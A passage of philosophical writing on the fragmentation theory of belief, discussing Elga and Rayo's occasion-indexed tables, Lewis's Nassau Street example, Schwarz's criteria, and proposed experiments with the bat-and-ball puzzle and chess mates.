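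Elga and Rayo know that a table with too many entries becomes a mere list of what somebody does, so they want the occasions to be fine enough to capture most of her behaviour but broad enough to leave a reasonably simple pattern. They deliberately say nothing about the mechanism in her mind. In their view, a description in terms of information is useful partly because it could apply to creatures whose minds work differently. This is a fair defence of the tables as descriptions, but predictions about new cases then have to come from somewhere else. Bassok and Holyoak explained why their algebra students transferred equations more readily than their physics students, and their explanation led them to further experiments. A table could record that difference but gives no reason to expect either group to transfer more readily than the other.

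Fragmentation's claim that each fragment guides behaviour on some occasion is riskier. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* uses this claim against Lewis. If he had a fragment in which Nassau Street ran east to west and the railroad was parallel to it, that fragment also contained the conclusion that the railroad did not run north to south. He should then have sometimes acted on this conclusion, for instance by walking east or west to see more of the railroad. But he may never have done so, and may only have failed to draw the conclusion from his two beliefs.

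Schwarz sets similar conditions for finding fragments in someone's mind. What she does must be best explained on some occasions by her taking something to be true and on others by her not taking it to be true, and she must not simply have changed her mind in between. A witness in one of Elga and Rayo's examples meets these conditions. She confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of police line-ups, but confidently helps an artist to draw a fat man without a beard. We can predict which face to expect on each occasion from a table with two entries, one for line-ups and one for drawings, but not from the description of her as confused.

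The bat-and-ball puzzle may provide a real case of this kind, but the existing experiment compared different people. A better experiment would take people who insist that their own prices, $100 and $10, differ by $100, and ask them an hour later how much more a $100 coat costs than a $10 hat. If they say $90 and then go back to defending their answer to the puzzle, it would be reasonable to say they have two fragments. If they give up that answer as soon as they do the subtraction, they probably just hadn't done it before.

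One could show chess beginners a position with a mate in two and have them confirm, one by one, each fact the mate depends on, with the list in front of them. If they miss the mate because the facts are in separate fragments, bringing the facts together should be enough for them to find it, whether there are three facts or eight. If the amount of work is the problem, they should still fail more often as the list gets longer, and they should do better with more time or a second board for trying out moves.
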